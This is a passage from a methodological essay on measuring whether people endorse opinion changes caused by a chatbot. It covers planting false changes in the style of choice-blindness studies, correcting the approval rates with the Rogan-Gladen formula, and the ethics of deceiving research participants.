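The researcher could instead misreport both scores, for example by telling Ruth that she had turned against free buses. That would also test whether she knows her present view, but it is a bigger deception and more likely to affect what she thinks. It would make a poor comparison with real changes, since a person who has changed her mind usually holds the new view.

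Planted changes should resemble the real ones as closely as possible. If the real changes average 35 points on important issues and the planted ones average 10 points on trivial ones, a difference in approval could come from their size or topic. The researcher should also use the same wording for both, since a more flattering description could raise approval by itself.

### Correcting for easy approval

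Suppose, using invented figures, that a researcher runs this experiment and 80% of participants say they are glad about their real changes. This doesn't show that participants truly endorse 80% of the changes and would still approve if they knew all the facts, because 60% also say they are glad about planted changes. In a third group of changes, which the researcher knows to be sound, people approve of 95%.

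Doctors face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from a test that sometimes gives a positive result for healthy people. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, and AI researchers now use it when a language model grades other models' answers and makes mistakes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by splitting the positive results into true and false ones. Here, approval is the positive result. If θ is the share of real changes that people truly endorse, then approval comes from 95% of those changes and 60% of the rest:

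$$0.80 = 0.95\,\theta + 0.60\,(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for θ gives the form that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses, with the false-positive rate subtracted from both the top and the bottom:

$$\theta = \frac{0.80 - 0.60}{0.95 - 0.60} \approx 0.57$$

So the researcher would estimate that people truly endorse 57% of their real changes, although they approve of 80%.

This is an estimate for the group, but the same rates can be used to interpret one person's report. An approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58. If Ruth is a typical participant, her approval raises the chance that she truly endorses her change from 57% to 68%.

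### When the two rates converge

The result depends heavily on how the researcher counts people who spot the false record. Suppose she plants changes on 100 people. Sixty say they are glad, 20 accept the record but aren't glad, and 20 object that they never changed. If she counts everyone, the approval rate is 60%. If she leaves out the 20 who objected, it is 60 out of 80, or 75%, and the estimate falls to

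$$\frac{0.80 - 0.75}{0.95 - 0.75} = 0.25$$

There is a reason to exclude participants who object that a planted change never happened. Real changes did happen, so someone who wouldn't endorse one can't reject it on those grounds. Counting the objections therefore makes false approval look rarer than it is. But people who object probably have firmer views, and those who remain may be unusually easy to please. The researcher should report the results with and without the objectors, even though people appear to endorse most of their changes by one figure and a quarter by the other.

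Small samples make this worse. If each of the three rates comes from 200 different people, then by a rough calculation the 57% estimate has a 95% range of 39% to 76%, and the 25% estimate has a range from below zero to 61%. Narrowing the second range to 10 points either way would take about 2,600 people for each rate.

The correction divides by Youden's J, the difference between how often people approve of sound changes and how often they approve of planted ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when J is small, the correction becomes unstable and the range of uncertainty can widen sharply. If people approved of planted and sound changes equally often, J would be zero. The researcher could not then estimate how many real changes people endorse, however large her sample, because people would approve at the same rate whether or not they endorsed the changes.

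The correction can also produce impossible answers. If 85% of people approved of planted changes, the estimate would be −50%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that this happens whenever the observed rate is below the false-positive rate. A negative estimate could be due to chance in a small sample, but in a large one it would suggest that planted changes are a poor model of the real changes that people don't endorse.

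### Are planted changes a fair comparison?

The most questionable assumption is that people approve of planted changes as readily as they approve of real changes they wouldn't endorse. They could approve of planted changes more readily or less readily.

Planted changes may be too easy to approve of. Ruth has favoured free buses all along, so if she is told that she used to be at 30, she may reasonably be glad that her view changed. A real change that she wouldn't endorse might leave her with a view that already makes her uneasy, which would make her less likely to approve of it. The researcher would then overestimate how often people approve of changes they don't endorse, and so underestimate how many changes they do endorse.

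Planted changes may also be too hard to approve of. When a chatbot really changes someone's mind, she usually remembers some of its arguments and may have repeated them to friends. Someone with a planted change has no such memories. If she approves less often for this reason, the researcher will underestimate false approval and overestimate true endorsement. This may be the more serious problem with a manipulative chatbot, since it gives people reasons to approve.

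Other users of the correction have a similar problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often different reviewers' comments on scientific papers were similar. The researchers measured a language model's error rates on 164 pairs of comments and applied them to 65,704 pairs. None of the 164 pairs consisted of two human-written comments, so the researchers had to assume that the error rates were the same for such pairs, which they call "a plausible but untested assumption". They could test it by having people check some of those pairs, but it is much harder to check whether Ruth truly endorses a change.

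Identifying sound changes is difficult for the same reason. The researcher can't choose them by asking who approves, because approval is what she is testing. She could use factual corrections, such as when someone thinks a local tax is twice as high as it is and changes her mind after seeing the official rate. But people may welcome a factual correction more readily than a change in their values. If they would approve of only 85% of sound changes to their views on housing, the estimate rises from 57% to

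$$\frac{0.80 - 0.60}{0.85 - 0.60} = 0.80$$

The researcher can't be sure of either comparison, so she should calculate the estimate for a range of plausible rates. The experiment would be useful even without a precise estimate. If people approved of 90% of real changes and 88% of carefully matched planted ones, it would be hard to argue that a high approval rate showed the chatbot was harmless. If they instead approved of only 15% of the planted ones, the argument that people will approve of almost anything would look much weaker.

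### Deceiving participants

A researcher who plants a change in people's earlier answers has to lie to them about their past opinions. Choice blindness researchers have done this for years, and their consent procedures are a reasonable starting point.

In the 2018 experiments, Strandberg and colleagues told participants the general purpose of the study beforehand, but not that they would alter some answers. Participants could leave at any time and ask the researchers to erase their data. After the follow-up a week later, the researchers explained everything and asked for signed consent to use the data. They telephoned people who missed the follow-up so that nobody would go on believing the false answers. The Tübingen team also asked for consent both before and after explaining the trick. Marchant and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether they had suspected the fake error message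 or the actor, and none had.

A researcher who asks for consent after an experiment is relying on the participant's later approval of what was done to her. The participant is in a better position than Ruth because she has just learned exactly what the researcher did, and she can keep her data out of the study. But she can't undo the deception, and she may agree only because refusing would be awkward.

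Explaining the trick at the end may not undo its effects either. False feedback can shift political opinions for at least a week, and a study of planted changes might do the same to views that affect how people vote. The researcher can reduce the risk by asking about approval straight away and explaining the trick in the same session. She should also avoid asking people to justify approving of a planted change, since arguing for a false answer seems to strengthen its effect. She could choose issues that matter less to people, but their views on those issues would probably be weaker and they would approve of planted changes more readily, so the results would be a worse guide to Ruth's case.

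Explaining an altered answer can change how people respond later, even when they know it was altered. *Open-label choice blindness* summarises an experiment by Artenie, Olson and colleagues (2023) in which 147 students filled in a questionnaire about experiential avoidance, the tendency to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings. One group then explained three of their real answers. A second explained answers that the researchers had secretly altered to show less agreement, and a third explained altered answers while knowing about the alteration. A week later, both groups with altered answers agreed less with those items. The change didn't spread to their overall avoidance scores, or to their ratings of depression and life satisfaction.

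Suspicion limits how many changes a researcher can plant. In the Tübingen experiment with faces, the odds that someone would report a swap rose by about half with each additional swap. A participant who catches one planted change may doubt everything else the researcher tells her, including her real scores. Planting at most one change per person, at the end, would be safer. A random half of the participants could get a real change in that position instead, so that any difference in approval wouldn't be due to the order of the questions. This design needs many more participants than one that plants several changes on each person.

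A researcher could avoid most of the deception by telling participants beforehand that some of the records will be wrong on purpose, and asking them to catch the errors. Participants would then have agreed to see false records without knowing which ones were false. People given similar instructions still missed some swapped faces, so some participants would probably accept a planted change. The researcher could ask those who did whether they were glad about the change. But people watching for errors would probably catch changes to their firmest views, so the researcher would learn mostly about loosely held opinions.
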